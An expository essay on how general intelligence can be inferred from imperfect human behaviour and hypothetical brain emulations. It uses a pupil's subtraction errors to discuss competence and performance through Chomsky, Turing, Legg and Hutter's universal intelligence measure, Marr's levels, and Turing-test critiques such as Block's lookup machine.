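# Inferring general intelligence from human behaviour and emulated minds

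## What is inferred, and from what evidence

Inferring general intelligence from human behaviour means using what people do, including their mistakes, to infer an ability that extends beyond anything they have done. Everyone makes small inferences of this kind. For example, a teacher who has marked thirty of a pupil's additions concludes that the pupil can add, which includes sums that nobody will ever set. Philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what justifies such inferences and how far they can go. The most ambitious version starts with ordinary, error-prone people, or a computer copy of one person's brain, and infers an ability to solve problems of almost any kind without the errors found in the original behaviour.

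### A pupil's subtraction

Suppose a pupil is learning column subtraction. Every time she is given 205 − 68, she writes 263 instead of 137, because she takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 8 − 5 gives 3, 6 − 0 gives 6, and the 2 comes down unchanged. On other problems she occasionally writes a wrong digit that she would correct if she looked again. On problems with twenty digits in each row, she loses her place, skips a column or does one twice, and gets a garbled answer.

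Her 263 is a systematic error, one that recurs in the same way because the person's procedure or belief is wrong. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, count a child's errors as systematic if some procedure produces them and predicts both which problems the child will miss and which digits the child will write. Her faulty procedure appears in their catalogue as "Smaller-From-Larger", with 81 − 38 = 57 as the example. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, counts 76 such faults in subtraction alone.

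The stray digits are slips, irregular errors that the same person would often not repeat on the same problem. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as the error a person makes when she does something she did not intend to do. VanLehn gives the example of writing 5 for 7 − 3, and notes that experts make slips too. For that reason, people commonly attribute slips to noise in information processing, and systematic errors to mistaken or missing knowledge.

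The pupil loses her place because of a limit on how much she can remember, attend to or get through. Such a limit shows when someone carries out a procedure well enough on short problems but fails on longer ones, and it shifts with circumstances. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), a paper on testing AI systems that takes many of its cases from psychology, mentions a student who cannot solve a mathematics problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. Squared paper might be enough to help the pupil keep her place.

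A slip and a limit can look alike in a written answer. Suppose a student slips on one digit in fifty. Even if she never lost her place, she would write a twenty-digit answer without a slip only about two times in three. A teacher looking at a single wrong answer could not tell whether a slip or a limit had caused it.

The girl who answers 263 to 205 − 68 takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. What we say she can do depends on how we idealise her, that is, which of her real limits or disturbances we describe as absent. If we leave out only her slips, she always answers 263 but still gets lost in long problems. If we leave out her memory limits too, she applies the same wrong procedure without error across a thousand columns. She can subtract only if we also leave out the systematic error. We can leave out slips and memory limits by imagining her own procedure running undisturbed,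 but to leave out the systematic error we have to replace that procedure with a different one. Her answers to 205 − 68 do not supply the replacement. Arithmetic or her teacher does, and perhaps other behaviour of hers would too, such as protesting that nobody can spend 68 pence out of 205 and have 263 left.

### Competence and performance

The two sides of this distinction are usually called competence and performance, terms that come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. More generally, competence is the ability or knowledge that one credits to a person. Performance is what the person does on a particular occasion, which depends on competence but also on memory limits, fatigue, distraction and motive.

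Chomsky's theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly, lives in a community where everyone speaks alike, and is unaffected by memory limits, distractions and errors in applying that knowledge. This idealisation helps explain sentences such as the one that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Hardly anyone can follow it at first hearing, but on Chomsky's account the rules of English allow it and the difficulty lies in memory. The twenty-digit subtraction is a similar case. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and Chomsky says that both the linguist and a child learning to talk have to work out from it the rules that speakers have mastered.

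Chomsky's ideal speaker makes no errors in applying knowledge, and he explicitly rules out characteristic errors too. But the pupil who answers 263 is arguably not misapplying what she knows. Brown and VanLehn think that systematic errors mostly reflect mistaken beliefs about the skill. If so, the faulty rule is part of what she knows, or thinks she knows, and competence in this sense can include mistaken rules.

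Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. If the standard is correct subtraction, a pupil who consistently gets borrowing wrong lacks competence on problems that need it, however rested she is. The definition relies on a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what counts as correct, rational or better that observation alone does not supply. They acknowledge this, and use the definition to warn against hasty inference: a student who cheats does well without the competence, and an anxious one does badly despite having it. This definition and the previous one treat slips and limits in much the same way, but they differ on systematic error, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

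### What "general intelligence" can mean

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many different domains, including new ones, rather than a single skill such as subtraction. The term can refer to a population, a person or a mathematical ideal.

In psychology, general intelligence is often a statistic of a population, such as the g factor, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. IQ scores are also relative. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that testers now scale the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100, so an individual's IQ always describes how they did relative to some larger group. Both measures require a group whose members differ. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, however broad, the tests would show no variation to summarise, but that wouldn't mean nobody was intelligent.

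The versatility of one person is something else. Change the rules of chess, as Legg and Hutter suggest, and Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, would be useless until engineers reworked it. That is a claim about Kasparov, and it would hold if he were the only human being alive. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence at this level, as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceptual and cognitive processes. "Maximal" matters here. People often do not use what they have, and the authors cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between measured intelligence and typical intellectual engagement. (The same paper treats *general* intelligence as variance that different performances share, so both meanings can turn up within one article.)

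Then there is the formal ideal. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any system whatever, and they began with a sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, for them, is anything that takes in the history so far and produces a next action, or a probability for each possible action; a human pushing buttons on a keyboard qualifies. An environment is anything that sends back observations and rewards. Chess fits this mould, and so does a school test or a coin-guessing game. The agent's intelligence is then

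$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The measure adds up how well the agent would do in every computable environment, with the simple ones counting for most. Deep Blue scores poorly because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment, which carries little weight, and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

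The weighting builds Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, into the definition. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a common test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, but the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then gives 58. People answer 10 because they favour the simpler rule, and test-setters mark 10 as correct for the same reason. This preference is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the same data.

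Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, since no program can work out $K$ for every environment, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a practical test. AIXI, their theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is also uncomputable. Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score. Humans should manage the very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether we would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

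The formula also does not distinguish competence from performance. Whatever function $\pi$ describes the pupil's actual behaviour will include her slips, her wandering attention and her answers of 263, and $\Upsilon$ scores all of it. To score her competence, someone must first decide which corrected version of her behaviour to put in. Gignac and Szodorai make the related complaint that Legg and Hutter's definition mentions neither maximal capacity nor the novelty of the goals. A formal ideal of intelligence can therefore rank agents once they are specified, but it does not show how to derive the agent one wants to rank from an imperfect person.

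### Where the evidence comes from

The most limited evidence is a sample of one person's behaviour, such as the pupil's exercise book. It is finite, and what it can show depends on which problems it contains. If her teacher has set only problems like 87 − 34, where every top digit is the larger, always taking the smaller digit from the larger gives the right answers, and the book would look the same if she subtracted correctly. No one can repeat a trial exactly, either. When she meets 205 − 68 again she is older, maybe tired, and may remember what she wrote before. VanLehn warns that systematic errors come and go over short periods, often with no teaching in between. If her answer changes, she may have slipped on one occasion, or she may have learnt something.

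Pooling the behaviour of many people adds breadth. Thirty exercise books cover more kinds of problem than one, and some of them contain the correct borrowing that hers lacks. Slips also tend to cancel out, because different pupils slip on different digits. Researchers can fit a behavioural model to a record like this, which models what people do without copying how their brains do it. But pooling does not remove errors that many pupils share. The most common answer to 205 − 68 will be the correct 137 if eighteen pupils in a class of thirty borrow correctly, but 263 if eighteen take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. (Language is different, because what a whole community of speakers regularly says has a fair claim to be correct.) Taking the best or most common answer to each problem may also describe a pupil who does not exist, and it leaves open what this particular girl can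 do.

An emulation would let an experimenter study a single person under controlled conditions. It is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has made one of a human brain, so for now it is a thought experiment. An experimenter could set an emulation of the pupil 205 − 68 a thousand times from the same starting state, with small random disturbances from run to run, and count the answers. An error that turned up in nearly every run would hardly be a slip. The experimenter could then change one condition and hold the rest fixed, for example by letting the pupil rest first, giving her an hour instead of a minute, providing squared paper, or asking about pence instead of bare digits. Besides what the pupil did, which her exercise book records, the experimenter would then have evidence of what she would have done,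 including on problems that nobody ever set her.

The experimenter would still have to choose which conditions count as ideal. An hour and some squared paper seem fair. But a few months of good teaching would presumably also turn 263 into 137, and somewhere between the two the experimenter starts creating an ability instead of revealing one.

### Where people disagree

There are four broad positions on this question. Some hold that a real competence lies behind imperfect behaviour, and that science can infer it much as it infers other hidden causes. Others think a learner with a large and varied enough record of behaviour could recover the general ability without examining anyone's brain. Those who would start from a copied brain want to reproduce the person first, errors included, and only then idealise by giving the emulation more time, more runs and better conditions. Sceptics argue that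 finite behaviour does not determine any particular competence, because several incompatible hypotheses can fit all the evidence equally well. This problem is called underdetermination. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10 under one rule and 58 under another.

Five questions divide them:

1. Can anyone separate errors from abilities without a standard of correctness from outside, or is 263 a mistake only because we already know arithmetic?
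2. Does one person's behaviour ever show a general ability, given that each of us has tried only a small range of problems?
3. Can an abstraction from human behaviour outperform the people it came from, and if so, where does the improvement come from?
4. Could a learner feasibly extract it, with a realistic number of examples and a realistic amount of computing?
5. Does access to the brain's mechanism remove the ambiguity that behaviour leaves, or does the same ambiguity return when someone has to interpret the mechanism?

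## The view that a real competence lies behind imperfect behaviour

Defenders of a real competence think that psychologists can treat the subtraction pupil as physicists treat a rolling ball. Physicists can work out how a ball would roll without friction, although nobody has seen one do it, and then add the friction back to predict how real balls roll. The pupil's knowledge is one cause of what she writes, and tiredness and a short memory are others. A theory may describe her knowledge by itself, as long as her knowledge and the other causes together account for her answers. The clearest example of such a theory comes from mathematics and also concerns a person doing sums.

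### Turing's clerk

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked which numbers such a person could work out by a definite method. To answer, he had to say exactly what a clerk with pencil and paper can do. Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint the central passage in *Turing and Post on Computability*.

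Turing starts with the paper, which is divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. The page's two dimensions are only a convenience, so he replaces it with a tape, a single row of squares. The clerk uses a finite number of different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. She can also see only a limited number of squares at once, a limit Turing calls B, and has to look again to see more. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. One has to compare them figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

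The clerk's "state of mind" covers whatever else affects her next step, such as a digit she is carrying. Turing allows only finitely many states of mind too, since otherwise some would be so alike that she would confuse them. He thinks this limit hardly restricts what she can compute, because she can write down anything more she needs to keep track of. Then he breaks her work into the smallest possible steps. In one step she can change one symbol she is looking at, or move her gaze to a square at most a fixed distance away, and she may also enter a new state of mind. The symbols in view and her current state of mind determine which step she takes and her next state of mind.

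A finite table can therefore list everything the clerk might do, with one line for each combination of state of mind and visible symbols. A machine that follows the same table does the same work, and we now call it a Turing machine. For readers who find "state of mind" too vague, Turing replaces it with a written note. The clerk does one step at a sitting and then forgets all about it, so the note she leaves must explain how to do the next step and write the next note.

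Correct subtraction needs only a small table of this kind. A child who works from right to left has to remember only one thing between columns, which is whether she has borrowed from the next one. In 205 − 68 she borrows, takes 8 from 15 and writes 7. She borrows again, takes 6 and the earlier borrowed 1 from 10, and writes 3. The 2 then becomes 1. Two states of mind, borrowed and not borrowed, are enough for numbers of any length. (A one-row tape needs some extra bookkeeping to find the right digits.) The pupil who writes 263 needs only one state, because she treats each column separately. Both procedures are finite and answer infinitely many problems, so Turing's analysis explains how a limited person can have an unlimited ability, but it does not establish which ability this girl has.

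Turing kept the human limits that shape how a clerk has to work: a small field of view, a limited ability to tell symbols apart and limited memory. He wrote that his definitions were justified because human memory is "necessarily limited". He left out slips, boredom, death and the price of paper, which only spoil the work or cut it short.

Turing also showed that one machine with a fixed table of rules can do the work of any other, if its tape begins with a coded description of the machine it has to copy. A clerk who can follow any written instructions has this kind of generality. But someone has to write the instructions, and general intelligence includes finding a method when nobody has supplied one.

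### Clauses inside clauses

Chomsky removes memory limits from his ideal speaker, and the main evidence for doing so comes from sentences with clauses nested in their middle. "The mouse died" is easy and "the mouse that the cat bit died" is manageable, but most people lose track of "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", an example from *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025). By the time a reader reaches "chased", she has read three nouns and no verbs. She must then match the verbs to the nouns in reverse order, "chased" with the dog, "bit" with the cat and "died" with the mouse. Each further level adds one more noun to hold in memory, but with a pencil she can draw a line from each noun to its verb.

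By contrast, "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" uses the same type of clause, but each noun gets its verb at once, so the listener has nothing to store up. Chomsky cites a mathematical result that an ideally efficient device for analysing sentences, even with a bounded memory, can handle endless chains that grow to the right, like this one, or to the left, like "John's brother's father's uncle", but cannot handle endless nesting. A limit on memory therefore predicts which sentences people will find hard.

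Chomsky distinguishes acceptable sentences, which people find natural and understand at once without analysing them on paper, from grammatical sentences, which the rules of the language allow. He considers "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" grammatical but not very acceptable.

Chomsky argues that no particular rule of English grammar could forbid deep nesting. Limiting how often a rule may apply would not help, because a sentence can become just as unmanageable through several different rules that each apply once. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* adds that the difficulty grows with each level instead of starting at a threshold, and that it changes if the innermost clause has a pronoun, as in "the cat that I chased". The gradual growth is weaker evidence against a grammatical ban than it seems, since Chomsky accepts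 that grammaticality may also come in degrees. The effect of the pronoun is better evidence, because the grammar accepts "I" and "the dog" equally as subjects.

The same paper describes the reverse case, in which people often say things like "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" but recognise on reflection that they are wrong. So people can have trouble with sentences they accept as correct, and easily produce sentences they reject. This is hard to explain if a speaker has only habits of speech and no separate knowledge of the rules.

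None of this evidence extends to sentences of unlimited length. *COGS* (2020), a test of how language-processing programs generalise, cites a 1974 experiment by Blaubergs and Braine in which people understood only three to five levels of nested clauses, even when each new clause came at the end of the sentence, where it is easier to follow.

### The argument from productivity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) turn this idealisation into an argument about how the mind works. People can understand indefinitely many sentences and think indefinitely many thoughts. Their brains are finite, so they cannot have stored each one. They must build complex thoughts from parts, using rules that can be applied again to their own results, much as a child who can add can do sums she has never seen. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against connectionists, who model the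 mind as a network of simple connected units, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought had no way to represent such structure.

Opponents of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reject their starting point, because nobody has ever understood more than a finite number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that no argument from first principles can settle whether this finite record reflects a finite capacity or an unbounded one with limited resources, but they point out that people often do better with more time, stronger motivation or pencil and paper. These changes seem to affect a speaker's available memory and attention rather than her knowledge of the language. They also think that treating the capacity as unbounded is good discipline for theorists, because otherwise someone could "explain" subtraction by storing a list of problems and answers.

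The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland replied that people struggle with even moderately nested sentences, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". They argued that a theory of the mind should therefore not start with a mechanism that handles nesting flawlessly. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences show only that people cannot untangle some structures, which a theory of competence plus limited memory already predicts. To deny productivity, a critic would have to show that people cannot handle any structure of this repeating kind, but people follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" without effort.

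That reply succeeds against the claim that nesting refutes productivity. Their further conclusion, that the mind cannot be a connectionist network, is weaker. It depends on the difference between a Turing machine, which can get more tape while its program stays the same, and a network, in which extra units change the connections and so change the machine. But a person who uses pencil and paper gains memory outside her brain, and a network that could read and write would benefit from paper too. Her improvement with paper suggests that her procedure can handle more than her unaided memory allows, but it doesn't show what sort of mechanism carries out the procedure.

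### What is computed, and how

In *Vision*, the psychologist David Marr (1982) makes a related distinction between three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information. The first is what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute, the second is the representation and step-by-step method it uses, and the third is the physical parts that carry out the method. A child who adds from right to left and carries digits may use the same method as a cash register, with very different parts.

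Marr explains why a cash register adds by appealing to what shoppers would consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Changing the order of the goods, or splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately, should not change the total. Someone who buys an item and returns it should have spent nothing overall. These conditions define addition, however the register carries it out.

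The pupil fails a version of the refund test. If she has 205 pence and spends 68, her method gives 263 left. If she then returns what she bought, she has 331 instead of the 205 she started with. So the purpose of subtraction explains why 137 is right. But at Marr's top level, her written work can also be described as finding the difference between the two digits in each column, which she does perfectly. Which description we choose depends on what we think she is doing the sum for. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* likewise treats this level as the place where a scientist decides what needs explaining, so an investigator who calls her task "subtraction" has already decided that 263 is an error.

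Marr's levels also show how performance can reveal a method. Different methods tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed a method the brain might use to match the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain does not use it, so they proposed another but kept their account of what the matching has to achieve. The failures that an idealised theory leaves out can therefore be the best evidence of the method that produced them.

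### Three justifications for idealising

People who idealise can appeal to three quite different justifications, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One criterion is causal separation, which a disturbance meets if it could go away while the rest of the process stayed the same. The pupil's slips and her losing her place meet it, because sleep or squared paper may prevent them without changing what she does with a column that has 5 above 8. The faulty procedure itself produces her answer of 263, so that error is not causally separate.

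Another is explanatory gain, which justifies an idealisation if it leads to a theory that explains more. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the only test of a scientific idealisation is whether it leads to successful science in the long term. Suppose we credit the girl with correct subtraction and blame some interference for 263. The interference would have to occur exactly when the upper digit is smaller, and make her subtract it from the lower digit each time, which just redescribes her faulty procedure. If we credit her with the faulty procedure instead, we can predict both 263 here and the correct answer to 87 − 34 without further assumptions.

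This verdict could change with more evidence. If she counts change correctly in a shop, the better theory might be that she understands subtraction but has learned a bad method for doing it on paper. Even then, the understanding we credit her with explains what she does with coins, and we cannot assume that it also guides her written work.

The remaining justification appeals to the person's own aim. The girl wants to know what is left when 68 is taken from 205, and she would presumably reject 263 if someone put the coins in front of her. Of the three justifications, only this one leads directly from her written work to 137. It is also the weakest evidence of an ability, because people can aim at things they cannot do. A beginner on the violin, for example, tries to play in tune but cannot yet do it. To credit the girl with subtraction, we would need to know that she could get from 263 to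 137 on her own, for instance by noticing that her answer conflicts with the coins and revising her method.

The student's aim is hard to identify too. She is also trying to follow what she takes to be the teacher's rule, and she follows it faithfully. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended human rationality partly by appealing to people's own considered judgements. Saul Kripke, however, denied that facts about what someone would do in ideal conditions could settle which rule she means.

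An ordinary person has many mistaken beliefs, so anyone who infers an error-free general intelligence from her has to rely on her aims or on an outside standard.

### What would count against a competence

Critics complain that a theory of competence can survive any evidence, because its defenders can count success as proof of competence and blame failure on memory or distraction. Chomsky adds to the problem by doubting that anyone will find an operational test of grammaticality. He says any proposed test must agree with native speakers' intuitions in the clear cases, although speakers can be wrong about what they know.

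Defenders can reply that "memory got in the way" is also an empirical claim. It predicts that nesting will be harder than chains of the same length, and that pencil and paper will help. Chomsky also thinks that a clause inside another of the same type is harder than other kinds of nesting, which limited memory alone does not explain. He suggests that we have a separate procedure for each type of phrase and find it hard to start one that is already running. This looks ad hoc, but experimenters can test it by comparing sentences with the same depth of nesting but different types of clause.

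The critics still have a point, because a theorist who can always revise the account of performance may never have to give up a claim about competence. If that experiment failed, Chomsky would drop the suggestion about procedures and keep the grammar. Emil Post, who published an analysis much like Turing's in the same year, saw a similar danger in mathematics. In the paper that Epstein and Carnielli reprint, he insists that the link between human calculation and its formal definition is a working hypothesis about *Homo sapiens*, and warns that presenting it as a mere definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

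A defender should therefore say in advance which disturbance is to blame and what would happen without it. If haste is the proposed cause of the pupil's 263, we can give her an hour. If she still writes 263, haste was not the cause, and if removing every other plausible disturbance doesn't help either, the claim that she can subtract on paper has failed. Mistakes that appear whenever the upper digit is smaller, even in a two-digit sum, suggest a fault in her procedure rather than her memory. Improvement that comes only after teaching also counts against a claim of competence.

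Success can also mislead. A pupil who has memorised the answers to last year's test will do well on it even without understanding the method, so a teacher should change the numbers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues similarly that when an AI system that produces text scores highly on a grammar test, the score does not establish grammatical competence if shallow shortcuts could have produced it.

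That paper also takes up the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 demand that anyone who compares people with machines should match the conditions and allow for the constraints on both. Millière and Rathkopf give an example that Andrew Lampinen has also examined. People had outperformed language models on subject-verb agreement in nested clauses, but only the people had received extra context.

Later work suggests that such details matter. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested models on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar. More demanding ways of asking lowered the scores, most of all for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reports that models show more linguistic competence in their internal activity than in their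 answers. However, a gap between two measures does not prove that the higher one reflects the system's competence, because a system can contain information that it has no way to use.

### Is the capacity really infinite?

Another objection is to the word "infinite". Langendoen's *Just How Big Are Natural Languages* quotes Pullum and Scholz, who wrote in 2005 that "it has never been shown that natural languages have infinitely many expressions". Linguists often argue that English has infinitely many sentences because any sentence can be made longer, for example by putting "I know that" in front. Pullum and Scholz think this argument is either unsound or assumes its conclusion. It requires the result to be a sentence of English however long it gets, and someone who doubts that English has infinitely many sentences need not accept that.

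The apparent infinity of language may come from the notation. A grammar written as rules that build sentences will generate infinitely many if a rule can apply to its own results without limit. Pullum and Scholz prefer to write a grammar as a set of conditions that any sentence must meet, which leaves the number of sentences open. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) argues that the usual reasoning is circular, because linguists cite infinity to show that grammars need rules that apply to their own results, then cite those rules to show that language is infinite. The paper concludes that treating language as infinite is a modelling choice.

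Linguists disagree about how many sentences a language has. Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, thinks that a simple inductive argument establishes that there are infinitely many, but he also reports clear evidence of languages that seem to lack the repeating devices, such as Dyirbal and Pirahã. Langendoen and Paul Postal once argued for an even larger infinity of sentences than the usual one. Since competent linguists looking at much the same speakers arrive at such different totals, the speakers' behaviour probably doesn't determine the total.

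Fodor and Pylyshyn give a good answer in a footnote. Their argument need not assume infinite capacity. One can look for the theory that captures the most regularities with the fewest independent assumptions, and if that theory happens to allow infinitely many sentences, infinity is a by-product. On this reading, Pullum and Scholz may be right about infinity without weakening the case for competence, which requires only that people's knowledge extend well beyond what they have said or heard. A teacher can find out whether a child knows how to borrow when subtracting without settling whether the child could "in principle" subtract numbers too long to write in the lifetime of the universe. Likewise, a claim about someone's general intelligence requires only success on enough new kinds of problem.

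### When the limit is part of the ability

Chomsky can call memory limits "grammatically irrelevant" because his subject is grammar, but they are much harder to dismiss when the subject is intelligence. Intelligence tests often ask people to repeat digits backwards, and we admire good reasoners partly because they can hold several facts in mind at once. If we remove a person's memory limits to find her general intelligence, we may be adding to it.

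Some limits on what a person can show also shape what she learns. Psychologists often make an experiment easier so that a young child can show what she already understands about other people's thoughts, and they treat the difficulties they have removed as irrelevant to her competence. *Competence and performance revised* (2025) accepts this for factors that affect only what a child can show at a given time, but argues that other factors change the competence as it develops. For example, a child's skill at working out what speakers mean may affect what she attends to, and so what she later understands about minds. The paper also argues that researchers can tell the two kinds of factor apart by experiment.

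Suppose, for example, that the subtraction pupil loses her place so often that she never notices when two of her answers conflict. Using squared paper for one afternoon would straighten her columns but wouldn't change her procedure. Using it for a year might let her notice the conflicts and work out for herself how to borrow, and she would still know how after the teacher took the paper away. In that case, her wandering attention had kept her from learning to borrow, but it hadn't been hiding an ability she already had on the first afternoon.

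So "this girl without her memory limits" can mean two things. If the limits vanished today, she would keep her current beliefs and apply them, mistakes included, to much longer problems. If she had never had the limits, she would have learned different things, and might never have needed a method that deals with one column at a time. Her exercise book is fairly good evidence of what she would do in the first case, but almost no evidence of what she would do in the second.

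## The view that enough behaviour is sufficient evidence

A pupil's exercise book is a poor sample of what she can do, because somebody else chose the sums and she did each one once. Some people think that if we could ask her anything, for as long as we liked, her answers would eventually be enough to show how general her ability is, even if we didn't know what goes on in her head. A bolder version of this view is that a computer program could acquire general intelligence by learning from a large enough record of what people have written.

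### What one answer reveals

People already infer a good deal from a single answer. In *Who knows what?* (2026), Mercier, Morin and colleagues studied these inferences using fifteen-question trivia quizzes on American history, the solar system and superheroes. The first study reanalysed data from an earlier experiment, in which more than 800 Americans each learned one fact about each of five strangers, such as that the person had correctly said how old the Sun is. They then predicted whether the stranger had got each of the other fourteen questions right. Afterwards they took the quiz themselves, and the researchers marked the predictions by using the quiz results to work out what share of the people who knew one answer also knew another.

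The average predictions closely followed the true shares, which accounted for 75% of the variation. In a second study, 772 people sometimes learned that the stranger had answered the question wrong, and the figure rose to 83%.

Mercier and colleagues explain this with a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the stranger's competence $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $\beta$:

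$$P(\text{right})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-\beta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the gap into a probability, and $\varepsilon$ allows for luck and lapses of attention. An observer starts with a rough idea of how competent people generally are and revises it by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to levels of competence that make the observed answer likely. With the values the researchers fixed for their third study, a right answer to a question that about a quarter of people can answer raises the estimate of competence roughly six times as much as a right answer to one that three-quarters can answer. The model accounted for about 90% of the variation in people's average predictions, far more than two rules of thumb that made no allowance for luck.

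People did less well when they had to choose what to ask next. According to the model, the best question is one that the stranger has an even chance of getting right, because either result is then informative. The 296 people in the third study tended to choose such questions, but a simple rule (ask something harder after a right answer and something easier after a wrong one) described their choices slightly better than the model did.

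These studies test knowledge within a single theme, which is much narrower than general intelligence. Mercier and colleagues leave it to future work whether people can guess how much someone knows about astronomy from an answer about superheroes. *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, a follow-up on mental arithmetic by Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues, also found that people made accurate predictions from one answer, although they seemed to ignore whether the stranger had been given twenty seconds or forty. The researchers told observers only whether the answer was right or wrong, partly because a model of all the ways to get a sum wrong would be much more complicated. But a wrong answer can be informative. A teacher who sees that a pupil answered 263 to 205 − 68 can guess that the pupil subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

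The inference also relies on what people know about other people. Someone who can name an obscure moon of Saturn can nearly always name the Earth's, so a correct answer to one hard question is evidence that the person could answer many easier ones. We cannot assume that a machine finds the same questions hard, so one good answer from a machine is weaker evidence of how it would answer others.

### A conversation as a sample

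Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test of machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, treats this as a sampling problem. If you throw a hundred darts at random at a black board with a red patch, and 75 land on red, you can be fairly sure that more than half the board is red, although you have tested very little of it. Similarly, a judge who has held some conversations with a machine can draw conclusions about how it would do in others.

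Suppose we say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. We hold $k$ of them, chosen at random, and pass the machine if it replies sensibly in at least 75%. We don't require 100% because people sometimes say silly things too. The chance of passing a machine that lacks the capacity is then below $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in $10^{27}$ for a thousand. For three hundred, Shieber gives 1 in $10^{10}$, but his formula gives roughly 1 in 140 million.

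The arithmetic is sound, but no judge picks conversations at random from all possible conversations. Judges ask about the weather, childhood memories and chess, so strictly speaking the result covers only the kinds of conversation they draw from. Shieber points out that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier answers could do better than random sampling. That is true of a judge who looks for weak spots, but it doesn't help if all the judges have the same habits.

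He also notes that only the judge has the evidence, because a third person who reads the transcript cannot tell whether the judge asked only questions that the makers had prepared the machine for.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that sensible replies to every possible question would still not prove intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He first made the test as strong as he could. Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and typing stock questions about them, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and supposed that we can say exactly which replies are sensible. He also required only the capacity to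 reply sensibly to anything typed, so that a paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, still counts as intelligent.

Then he describes a machine that has this capacity. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When she answers, it keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, and types the fourth line of one of them. A more compact version stores a tree, with one reply for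 each thing the judge might say at each point.

This machine would sustain any conversation for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and typed it in. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play. Block claims that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as looking it up, do not count as intelligent. He does not require a mind to work like ours, and he would accept that Martians who reason quite differently are intelligent.

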